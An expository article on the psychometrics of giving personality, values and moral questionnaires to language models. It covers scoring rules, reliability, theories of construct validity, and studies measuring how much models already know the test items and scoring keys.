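# Testing language models for personality, values and attitudes: construct validity when the answers may be in the training data

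## How psychological tests work and how they are given to language models

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. It writes by making one such prediction after another. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given these models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality, values and moral attitudes in people, and have reported the scores as facts about the model. Many of these questionnaires have been on the internet for years, along with their scoring rules and published research on how people answer them, so a model may have been trained on a test before being given it. Whether its scores can still mean the same thing as a person's is a question for *psychometrics*, the science of psychological measurement.

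### Items, keys and scores

Psychologists call an attribute that they cannot observe directly, such as extraversion, a *construct*. An observer can see a person talk to strangers at one party and leave the next one early, but has to infer how extraverted the person is from many such episodes. To measure a construct, psychologists use an *inventory*, a questionnaire of many short statements, or *items*, each of which the respondent rates on a scale. This is a *self-report* method because the data are what respondents say about themselves. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), separates personality tests, which record typical behaviour, from cognitive tests, which measure speed or accuracy and in which a higher score means better performance.

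The most widely accepted description of personality, the Big Five, uses five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) introduced a 20-item inventory with four items for each trait, taken from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. Of the four extraversion items, which the IPIP website lists, two are *forward-keyed*, meaning that agreement raises the extraversion score, and two are *reverse-keyed*, meaning that agreement lowers it.

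The IPIP scoring rule gives a forward-keyed item 1 point for "Very Inaccurate", 2 for "Moderately Inaccurate", 3 for "Neither Inaccurate nor Accurate", 4 for "Moderately Accurate" and 5 for "Very Accurate". For a reverse-keyed item the order runs from 5 down to 1, which is the same as subtracting the ordinary number from 6. Suppose a respondent answers as follows:

| Item | Keying | Answer | Number | Points |
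|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | Moderately Inaccurate | 2 | 2 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | forward | Moderately Accurate | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | Very Inaccurate | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | Moderately Accurate | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

The scale score is the sum, 13. Possible scores range from 4 to 20, with a midpoint of 12. Many studies instead report the average per item, which here is 3.25. A scorer who forgot the reversal would get 11 and place the same person on the introverted side of the midpoint.

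Reverse-keyed items correct for the tendency to agree with any statement. If a respondent gives the same answer *x* to all four items above, the score is 2*x* + 2(6 − *x*) = 12 for any *x*, so the tendency does not affect the score. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, explains that he did not balance forward- and reverse-keyed items in his 120-item inventory because he cared more about the consistency of each scale. Balance also has a drawback, since a score of 12 looks like that of an ordinary, middling person. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, point out that a respondent who blindly picks the same option throughout can still get a valid-looking personality score.

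A score of 13 means little without other people's scores to compare it with. Test instructions can also require respondents to compare themselves with others. One standard IPIP version tells them to describe themselves honestly in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, and promises them confidentiality. A language model has no age and no acquaintances, so a researcher who keeps that wording leaves the standard of comparison undefined.

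### The inventories that recur

The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), one of the two Big Five inventories most relevant here, has 44 items that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...". Endings include "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", which is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the trait score. Respondents rate each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A handout for researchers, *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, lists all 44 items with the scoring key directly beneath them, so a single document in a model's training data could supply both. Eight of the ten openness items are forward-keyed, so a respondent who strongly agreed with everything would average 4.2 out of 5 on openness.

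The IPIP-NEO-300 is longer and measures narrower traits. It has ten items for each of 30 traits, called facets, with six facets in each of the Big Five. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built it as a free counterpart to a commercial inventory, the NEO PI-R. According to Johnson, Goldberg correlated people's answers to each of the 1,252 items then in the pool with their scores on the 30 commercial facets. For each facet, he started with the five items with the strongest positive correlations and the five with the strongest negative ones, relaxing the even split where one side correlated much better. He then replaced near-duplicates, items that did not fit the rest, and items that lowered the scale's consistency. Because he chose items largely by how people had answered them, the procedure does not guarantee that the same ten items belong together when a language model answers. The scoring key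 is public, and *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019) provides the raw answers of more than 20,000 people in an open archive.

Values tests are less direct. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) covers ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, power, tradition and benevolence. Each item briefly describes what matters to a person, and respondents say how much that person is like them. According to Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*, the European Social Survey uses a 21-item version as its Human Values Scale. GESIS, a German social science institute, explains that researchers using this version infer a respondent's values from those of the people the respondent sees as similar.

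The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures how much weight a person gives to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On the self-scoring form, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), six items count towards each concern, for a total between 0 and 30, and two more questions serve only to catch inattentive respondents. The form also gives the average scores of politically moderate Americans (20.2 for care, 12.6 for purity) and states the main finding, that liberals tend to score somewhat higher on care and fairness and much lower on the other three.

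The SD-3, or Short Dark Triad, covers narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating attitude to others) and psychopathy. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, studied the BFI-44, PVQ-40, MFQ and SD-3 because language model research often uses them.

### Giving the test to a model

Researchers usually put the test items unchanged into a prompt, the text that a model receives as input. The prompt contains an explanation of the rating scale, a statement to rate and space for the answer. Researchers also have to make several choices that rarely arise when testing people.

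Test procedures differ in whether the model sees its own earlier answers. An early study, *Who is GPT-3?* (Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, 2022), shows that results can depend heavily on this. The researchers gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the 21-item Human Values Scale and a 60-item inventory for the HEXACO model of personality, which has six traits, including honesty-humility. They put each item in a separate prompt, so the model answered it without seeing the other items or its answers to them. They also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. At zero the model gave a fixed answer, and at each of ten higher settings they collected 100 answers per item.

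GPT-3's personality scores fell broadly within the range of human samples. Its value scores were odd, because it rated almost everything as important, from tradition and conformity to novelty and independence. Miotto and colleagues then repeated the values test with what they called a response memory, in which each new prompt included all the earlier items and the model's answers to them. This produced a quite different set of values. On a scale where 6 is the highest importance, the average for security dropped from 5.87 to 2.69 and for power from 5.34 to 2.92, while benevolence fell only from 5.95 to 5.30. The scores now resembled those a person might give, with related values scoring alike. Miotto and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 cannot be expected to give human-like answers without such a memory. But some of the coherence could come from the prompt, because the earlier answers are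 part of the text that the model continues, and a system built to continue text may extend patterns in it.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the model's answer. The simplest method is to let the model write and look for a number or an option in the text. This works with any model, but some replies do not fit the scale. Miotto and colleagues discarded 1.73% of the HEXACO responses, mainly because GPT-3 had responded to the statement in words. Researchers can instead read the probabilities that a model assigns to possible continuations before it writes anything. Song and colleagues gave small open models a statement, five options lettered A to E and the unfinished sentence "I choose option", then took the letter with the highest probability as the answer.

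They also ran a version without letters, comparing the probabilities of the option texts themselves. Longer texts have lower probabilities simply because they contain more words, so for an option of *n* tokens (words or word pieces) with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they used the *n*th root of the product, (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). Reading probabilities avoids unusable replies and the randomness of sampling, and it lets researchers compare a model's whole spread of answers with that of a human population. But it requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always give. The probabilities can also favour a different answer from the one the model states, as in tests of language processing cited by Ye and colleagues.

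The researcher may also add a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a described person. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.51 lower on tradition when told to answer as an atheist than with no persona, and 0.13 to 0.47 higher when told to answer as a Hindu, Jewish, Muslim or Protestant respondent. These shifts match what Schwartz's theory predicts about religion and tradition. They are evidence of what GPT-4o has learned about religious people, but they do not show what the model itself tends to favour.

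### One respondent or many

Whether to use personas depends on what the researcher wants to describe. Some researchers want to describe the character of an assistant that millions of people use. Its manner affects their experience, and its values may affect safety. A high score on manipulativeness, for example, would be worrying if the score reliably predicted the model's behaviour. For these researchers, it is natural to treat the model as one person and test it as users encounter it, perhaps many times. Others want stand-ins for human participants, so they need one model to play many people. Miotto and colleagues imagined using models early in a project to look for candidate explanations of, say, polarisation or opinion change, and some survey researchers hope to simulate the opinions of whole populations.

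There is also a statistical reason to use personas. Psychologists judge an inventory largely by correlations, for instance whether people who score high on one extraversion item also score high on the next, and a correlation requires respondents who differ. Repeated runs of one model differ very little. Miotto and colleagues found that GPT-3's honesty-humility scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.17, against 0.50 to 0.71 in the human comparison groups, and that spread came from random sampling and changes in temperature. Giving the model different personas makes its answers vary more. Ye and colleagues describe this as treating the model as a population, and many of the studies that check whether a test is reliable or valid for language models do it.

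When a model takes a test as different personas, the variety in its answers comes from descriptions that the researchers wrote. In *Is persona enough for personality?* (2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo took a HEXACO test as 1,000 personas whose descriptions specified high or low levels of several traits. The test results matched the specified level in 3,594 of 5,000 cases, or 71.88%. When a description omitted a trait, the model tended to score high on it. A good match shows that the model can turn a description into fitting answers, which matters a great deal to someone who wants simulated participants, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves without an assigned persona.

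### What it means to know the answers

If a model has memorised the answers to an arithmetic test, its score overstates its skill, and new problems of the same kind will expose the difference. A personality inventory has no correct answers to memorise, because an item such as "Keep in the background" is true of some people and false of others. But a model can know which trait the item belongs to, which reply raises the score, and what profile the published research would lead a reader to expect. Han and colleagues tested 21 models and found that most had a good deal of this knowledge. Miotto and colleagues had already warned that GPT-3 might have seen their questionnaires in training, and that its answers could reflect this exposure, or knowledge of the expected profile, rather than its own characteristics. This is a problem because a model using such knowledge can give the same answers as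 a model with the corresponding tendency.

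## What construct validity requires

People can give the same answer for different reasons. One job applicant may say they enjoy parties because they do, and another because they think it will help them get a sales job. Before interpreting a score, psychologists therefore ask about the test's *reliability*, which is how consistent its scores are, and its *construct validity*, which is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

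### Reliability and its ceiling

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Test–retest reliability is how stable scores are when the same respondent retakes the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of a test that differ only in wording or format. Internal consistency is agreement among the items of one scale. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the common benchmark for established human tests.

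The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Agreement among items raises alpha, because the total score varies more when the items rise and fall together across respondents. Four items, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, give a total variance of 4 + 12 × 0.4 = 8.8 and an alpha of 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.8) = 0.73. Ten such items would give 0.87, although their correlations are no higher. If all respondents answer identically, the variances are zero and alpha is undefined.

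Alpha shows that answers to a scale's items are consistent, but not why. Suppose a model answers a scale of forward-keyed items as a hundred personas that differ only in how readily they agree with any statement. Each persona gives the same number to every item, and alpha is exactly 1. A model that had learned which items belong to an extraversion scale, and which of them are reverse-keyed, could also come close to 1 by applying that knowledge to each persona's description. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity". They accepted correlations among items as support for a test only where the theory of the trait predicts them. According to Lin, contamination can produce this kind of misleading coherence, which can disappear when prompts depart from familiar wording.

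High test–retest reliability does not show that a score is meaningful either. At a temperature of zero, a model gives almost identical answers each time, but this may also be the setting least like ordinary use. Lin compares a stable but meaningless score to the reading of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stays at the top of its scale and gives little information about the water.

Low reliability, on the other hand, limits what any validity study can find. Psychometricians treat an observed score as a true score plus random error, and define reliability as the true score's share of the variance. If the errors in two measures are unrelated,

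observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation is limited to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, and a measure of how talkative a model is in conversation has a reliability of 0.45. The limit is √0.36 = 0.60, and a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.30. A weak correlation between scores and behaviour may therefore mean only that the researchers measured the behaviour unreliably. The formula holds only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a model completes two questionnaires in one conversation, a chance answer on the first can influence its answers on the second, and the observed correlation can exceed the limit.

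### The nomological network

An employer who wants a test to predict sales can compare its scores with later sales. This comparison tests *predictive validity*, and it requires no theory of what the test measures. No single outcome can settle whether a test of anxiety or extraversion works. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by its place in a *nomological network*, the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable behaviour. At least some of the laws must involve observations.

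Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or might equally measure academic ambition. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, vocational aims and values are negligible, which counts against ambition. Confidence that X measures anxiety comes from the whole pattern, including the absence of correlations that the theory does not predict.

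Cronbach and Meehl also thought that a group difference or a correlation could be too large to support a test's validity. Churchgoers should score higher than others on a scale of attitudes to the church, but the two groups should overlap, and an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect. Researchers seldom apply this check to persona studies. If a model's answers when it plays conservatives and liberals overlap less than the answers of real conservatives and liberals, the model's answers probably follow the label more closely than people's opinions follow their politics.

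Their discussion of coaching comes closest to the problem of contamination. If coaching improves a pupil's thinking at school as well as the test score, the test remains valid as a measure of intellectual functioning. If it improves only the score, the test has poor validity. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether training that changes its questionnaire answers also changes how it behaves elsewhere.

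Cronbach and Meehl preferred to estimate a test's degree of validity rather than declare it valid. Suppose that creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%. Researchers could make the same calculation for a personality score across many models if they had a separate measure of how well each model knows the test, and if the trait had nothing to do with that knowledge.

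Human tests often fall short of this standard too. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. When a critic faults a language model study for using an unvalidated test, the test may not have been validated for people either.

### Separating the trait from the method

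A test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. A test has *convergent validity* if it correlates with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* if it correlates clearly less with measures of different constructs. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones.

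One of their examples uses data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated their classmates' traits, and a word-association test also measured those traits. The table shows three of the traits, with reliabilities in parentheses and correlations between the two measures of the same trait in bold.

| | Courtesy, ratings | Honesty, ratings | School drive, ratings | Courtesy, words | Honesty, words | School drive, words |
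|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, ratings | (0.82) | | | | | |
| Honesty, ratings | 0.74 | (0.80) | | | | |
| School drive, ratings | 0.76 | 0.78 | (0.89) | | | |
| Courtesy, words | **0.13** | 0.14 | 0.14 | (0.28) | | |
| Honesty, words | 0.06 | **0.12** | 0.08 | 0.27 | (0.38) | |
| School drive, words | 0.12 | 0.15 | **0.16** | 0.27 | 0.32 | (0.36) |

Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is that the bold figures be well above zero, and these are tiny. Unreliability explains only part of this. For courtesy, reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.28 limit the observed correlation to √(0.82 × 0.28) = 0.48, so the estimated true correlation is 0.13/0.48, or about 0.27.

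Each bold figure should also exceed the figures in its row and column that pair different traits measured by different methods. Only school drive passes, by 0.16 to 0.15. Courtesy fails because its word test correlates slightly better with classmates' ratings of honesty (0.14) than with their ratings of courtesy (0.13).

A measure should correlate better with another measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits that use the same method. The matrix fails this requirement badly. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate 0.74, close to the reliability of either, which suggests that the classmates were largely recording one general impression of each child. A researcher who saw only that correlation could have reported that courteous children are honest. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same way whichever methods a researcher compares. Honesty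 and school drive are the most closely related pair within each method, but the order of the correlations does not hold across methods. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data showed strong method effects and almost no validity.

Most personality studies of language models would fill only the part of such a table for a single method. The Big Five Inventory and the IPIP scales have different authors and items, but both ask for ratings of short self-descriptions. The scoring keys to both can also be in a model's training data. Agreement between them is therefore close to reliability in Campbell and Fiske's sense, and knowledge of published tests would raise it just as a general impression raised the classmates' ratings. A much more different method would be to have people judge the model's conduct in ordinary tasks without seeing its questionnaire scores.

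Campbell and Fiske added that whether something counts as trait or method depends on the tester's purpose. A tendency to agree is a source of error in a test of extraversion but is what a test of suggestibility is meant to measure. Similarly, a model's recall of personality research spoils its personality score, but a study of what models know about psychology would aim to measure that recall.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

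By the 1980s psychologists had named many kinds of validity. Samuel Messick's influential 1989 account treated them as evidence for a single judgement about how well theory and data support a particular interpretation and use of scores. On this view, a questionnaire is not valid or invalid in itself. Lin applies this view to language models, arguing that a new kind of respondent changes what a score could mean, so evidence from people does not automatically transfer.

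Michael Kane's argument-based approach makes this view more practical. Researchers write down each inference that leads from the answers to their conclusion and test the doubtful ones. For a model, the chain might run from its ratings to a score of 13 on extraversion, from that score to the score it would get on other extraversion items, from there to its behavior with users, and then to a decision to deploy it. Contamination does not affect how the points are added up, but it threatens the inference to other items, because the model may have been trained only on the published ones. It also threatens the inference to the model's behavior with users.

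Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected this approach. They held that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of this causal relation but cannot replace it. Height and weight correlate strongly, for example, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Psychology's networks are also usually too loose to single out one attribute, since many things besides intelligence correlate positively with general knowledge and negatively with crime. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted validation research to study how an attribute affects scores. Some later theorists also gave up on the network without adopting their definition. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, for example, proposes separating the evaluation of theories from the validation of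 tests.

These positions disagree about whether a test is valid when a model's scores correlate exactly as the published research predicts because the model has learned that research. If validity only requires the observed correlations to match the predicted ones, the test is valid. Cronbach and Meehl would probably have looked further, because they also accepted evidence from coaching and from watching how respondents reach their answers. For Borsboom and colleagues, the test is invalid however good the match, because knowledge of the literature produced the scores. For Messick and Kane, the answer depends on the claim. The scores might support "this model can portray an extravert" but not "this model will be outgoing with users".

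They would also disagree about an extraversion questionnaire that predicted a model's behaviour well for reasons nobody understood. Kane's approach could justify using it to screen models as long as the predictions held up, but Borsboom and colleagues would not say it measured extraversion without evidence that extraversion caused the scores.

The requirement that the attribute exist is easier to meet for some constructs than for others. Lin argues that human anxiety presupposes experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, none of which researchers have established in current models. But researchers can define extraversion more modestly, as a *disposition*, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. They can observe whether a model tends to write at length, start new topics and express enthusiasm, regardless of its inner life. The causal condition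 is also easier to test in a model than in a person, because researchers can train two copies to differ in extraversion and check whether their scores differ.

### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* follow the unified view. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish them jointly. The textbook *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* ranks them among the most authoritative sources on measurement in the social sciences. The latest edition is from 2014, and Lin's 2027 review still relies on it. The *Standards* name five sources of validity evidence, and each depends on an assumption about the respondent.

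Evidence from *test content* concerns whether the items cover the construct. Test authors choose a few statements to represent a much larger set, and assume that respondents would treat the rest in the same way. This is reasonable if respondents have no particular familiarity with the chosen statements. But a model may have been trained on those statements many times and never on equally good ones that the test leaves out. Lin gives the Big Five Inventory as an example.

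The Standards also call for evidence about the *response process*, the way a respondent arrives at an answer. A person rating how well "Keep in the background" describes them presumably remembers social occasions and compares their own conduct with other people's. People forget and flatter themselves, but their answers still start from their own behaviour. A model may instead reproduce a typical answer, or work out which reply fits the profile it is supposed to have.

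Lin's example of a misleading process comes from a different kind of test, in which respondents must recognise that a speaker has caused offence without knowing it. The open model LLaMA2-70B did better on this test than people and GPT-4, despite doing poorly on most related tests. It was biased towards saying that characters did not know things, which happened to be the right answer. When researchers added stories in which the character probably did know, the model did not adjust its answers.

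*Internal structure* is the pattern of correlations among items. If extraversion items correlate more with one another than with neuroticism items, psychologists take this as a sign that people differ in an underlying trait. This inference assumes that most people do not know which items are meant to measure the same trait. A model that has read the scoring key could group the items by using the key. But knowing the key does not guarantee a good fit. In studies that Lin reviews, models' answers fit the human structure of personality inventories poorly. Lin suggests that the questionnaire method may be part of the reason, because a method that infers values from models' free-form writing largely reproduced the structure in Schwartz's theory.

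Researchers study *relations to other variables*, which include convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence, by comparing scores with outside measures. They assume that respondents do not know what correlations to expect, or at least do not arrange their answers to produce them. A model's training data may include the finding that conscientious people get better grades, and the model can then generate a matching score and grade for a fictional student. Such a correlation tests whether the model has learned the finding. Having learned it helps less when the outside measure is the model's own behavior in a task, because the model has to act consistently with its score.

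The last source, evidence about the *consequences of testing*, covers fairness and the effects of using scores. With people, testers can usually assume that one person's results do not change how the next person answers. Testers cannot assume this with language models, because researchers publish models' answers, scores and supposed personalities, and developers may train later models on those publications. Lin is more concerned with misuse, such as treating a stereotype from the training data as a model's own attitude, or using a chatbot's scores to describe the demographic group it was told to imitate.

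### Validity in machine learning

Machine learning researchers mostly assess models with *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and have only recently begun to use the vocabulary of construct validity widely. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks support their makers' claims. They began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, screening by GPT-4o mini left 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and coded the final 445.

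Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted evidence as modest as authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with similar ones, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate. On the 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

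One of the review's eight recommendations is about contamination. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to test for it, hold back some items, and check whether the source material was already in common training collections. Their concern covers partial answers and closely related information as well as memorised items. For a personality inventory, that would include its scoring key and published findings. Their coding also shows how easy it is to overlook the main question. They cite a benchmark built on established psychometric categories as an example of clear, widely agreed definitions. Psychologists may well agree on what "tradition" means as a human value, but that doesn't show whether a model's answers measure anything of the kind in the model.

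Skill tests have a related problem with discriminant validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied statistical methods that reduce many benchmark scores to a few underlying capabilities, as psychologists do with human abilities. The capabilities these methods extract often reflect the size of the language model. Larger language models do better on most tasks, so the scores correlate whether or not the tasks draw on the same skill. Personality scores from different models could mislead in the same way if newer models had both memorized more of the tests and learned to answer more agreeably.

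Lin's dual-validity framework, first published in June 2025, adds the rules of experimental design to those of psychometrics. Many studies of language models are also experiments, in which a researcher changes the persona or scenario and attributes the change in score to it. The researcher then needs evidence that the score measures the intended construct and that nothing else changed. Lin cites a cultural comparison that simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English, so any difference could come from culture or language. A model can also fill in details the researcher left out. Told that a product cost $8 instead of $5, one model inferred that competitors' prices had changed too, and its simulated demand at first rose with the price. Statistical tests can also mislead if they treat 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 independent participants.

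The evidence Lin requires depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to classify other people's texts mainly has to show that the classifications are accurate and reliable. Describing the model's own character requires construct validity. Using the model in place of human participants also requires a match with human data that holds when the prompt and task change. Drawing conclusions about the human mind requires evidence that the model's internal processes resemble ours in the relevant respect. This order is sensible, but a single study can make claims at several levels, and a paper that reports only how a model answers a questionnaire may still have "personality" in its title.

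Lin recommends that research on models' own character replace human constructs with *computational analogs*, which keep a construct's role in explaining behaviour without assuming a human mechanism. An analog of conscientiousness might be how systematically a model organises its answers and how long it keeps to a goal. A new measure of such an analog would have no published scoring key for a model to recall, at least at first. It would also have no human norms, so researchers could not use it to report that a model is more conscientious than the average person.

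## What a model can know about a test before taking it

A model's training data may contain a questionnaire's items, a list of the traits they measure, the scoring key, descriptions of how people usually answer, and studies that used the questionnaire. These give the model different kinds of knowledge, which threaten different kinds of validity evidence. A model can have one kind of knowledge without the others, so researchers have to test for each separately.

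### Five kinds of knowledge

A model that has memorized the *wording of the items* can finish "I see myself as someone who is..." with the word the Big Five Inventory uses. This threatens evidence from test content, because the model's answers to the 44 published statements may not generalize to other statements about the same traits.

A model may also know what each item measures, which threatens evidence from internal structure. Han and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o is shown an item from a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory and names both the inventory and the trait, extraversion.

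A model that knows the *scoring key* can choose a score and give the answers that produce it. To score high on extraversion, for example, it would disagree strongly with "tends to be quiet". This threatens evidence about the response process, meaning how the model arrives at its answers. Reverse-keyed items don't prevent this, because the model knows which items to reverse.

A model may know the *typical or admired profile*, meaning how people usually answer or which answers make a person look good. High agreeableness with low neuroticism is an admired profile, for example. This knowledge also threatens evidence about the response process. But models do not always use what they know. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, had 41 models answer the same items as themselves and as a typical person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter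 of models least willing to claim experiences such as distress endorsed distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a person. The most willing quarter changed little, from 0.54 to 0.58. The least willing models could evidently give a more human answer but did not do so when answering as themselves.

A model may have been trained on *published results* from a test, such as the finding that liberals score higher on care in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. This threatens evidence from relations to other variables. The model may also have been trained on studies of earlier language models, such as Miotto and colleagues' report on GPT-3. This threatens evidence about the consequences of testing.

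Asking a model whether it knows the published results is not a reliable way to find out. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes a test of three models on six sets of questions from public surveys, including Eurobarometer and the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of American voters. When the prompt named the survey and allowed the answer "unknown", the models declined to give the published figures in all 180 attempts. The researchers then removed that option and told the models to give their best recollection, and two of them did. One had an average error of 7.11 points, compared with 7.65 under a neutral prompt, and the other 7.27, compared with 8.84. These gains are small, and the change of prompt could have helped in some other way, but a refusal does not prove that a model has no relevant knowledge. Models can also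 be wrong about where their knowledge comes from. When asked for the source of their estimates, they named the right organisation or survey in 30 of 90 replies. They never named the Cooperative Election Study, and in 20 of the 45 replies about its questions they credited the Pew Research Center.

### Five tasks for 21 models

Han and colleagues set out to measure the first three kinds of knowledge: wording, traits and scoring. They released their study in October 2025, and it appeared in March 2026 in the *Findings* of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested 21 models from six families on four inventories (the BFI-44, PVQ-40, MFQ and SD-3), with five tasks for each inventory. They ran every task three times at a temperature of 0.7.

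Two tasks tested whether the model knew the wording of the items. In the first, the researchers gave the model only the name of the inventory and an item's number, and asked it to reproduce the item. They removed refusals, converted the remaining answers and the original items into *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and computed the cosine similarity between each answer and its original. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. In the second task, they hid the most informative word of an item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and counted how often the model supplied exactly that word. A psychology expert chose the words to hide. Three more annotators made their own choices, and the four agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the inventory (1 is perfect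 agreement and 0 is chance).

To test knowledge of what items measure, the researchers showed a model an item and a list of the inventory's traits, and asked which trait the item belonged to. They scored the answers with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong assignments and omissions. For each trait, let *p* be the share of the items assigned to it that really belong there, and *c* the share of its true items that the model found. Then

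F1 = 2*pc*/(*p* + *c*)

The BFI-44 has eight extraversion items. A model that assigned ten items to extraversion, including all eight correct ones, would have *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, for an F1 of 0.89. The reported figure is the average across traits.

The remaining tasks concern scoring. In option scoring, the model received an item, its trait and the response options, and had to give the number of points each option earns. In target matching, it also received a target score (the lowest, middle or highest possible) and had to choose the option that earns it. Both tasks use the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the model's result and the correct one. The table gives averages over the four inventories.

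| Task | Measure | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number | similarity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, from a definition of the trait |
| Supply the hidden word | share correct | 0.39 | 0.79 | none available |
| Name the trait | F1 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20, guessing among five traits |
| Score the options | mean error | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60, guessing on a five-point scale |
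| Match a target score | mean error | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73, guessing on a five-point scale |

### How good is better than guessing?

The two baselines for scoring errors follow from simple counting. On a five-point item, a model that assigns points at random is equally likely to produce any of the 25 combinations of true and guessed score. Five combinations have an error of 0, eight have an error of 1, six have 2, four have 3 and two have 4. The average is

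(8 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 4)/25 = 40/25 = 1.60

For a scale with *K* points, the general formula is (*K*² − 1)/(3*K*).

In target matching, a guessing model picks one of the five options at random. If the target is 1 or 5, the possible errors are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2. If the target is 3, the possible errors are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. The expected error across the three targets is therefore (2 + 1.2 + 2)/3 = 1.73. For a six-point scale, such as the PVQ-40's, the two baselines are 1.94 and 2.17.

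A model can beat these guessing baselines without knowing which items are reverse-keyed. Suppose it scores every item as if it were forward-keyed. It makes no errors on forward-keyed items. On a reverse-keyed item it gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 where the key gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, for an average error of 2.4. Since 16 of the 44 items in the BFI-44 are reverse-keyed, its overall error in option scoring would be 16/44 × 2.4 = 0.87. In target matching, the same habit would produce an error of 0.97. Both figures are far below the guessing baselines.

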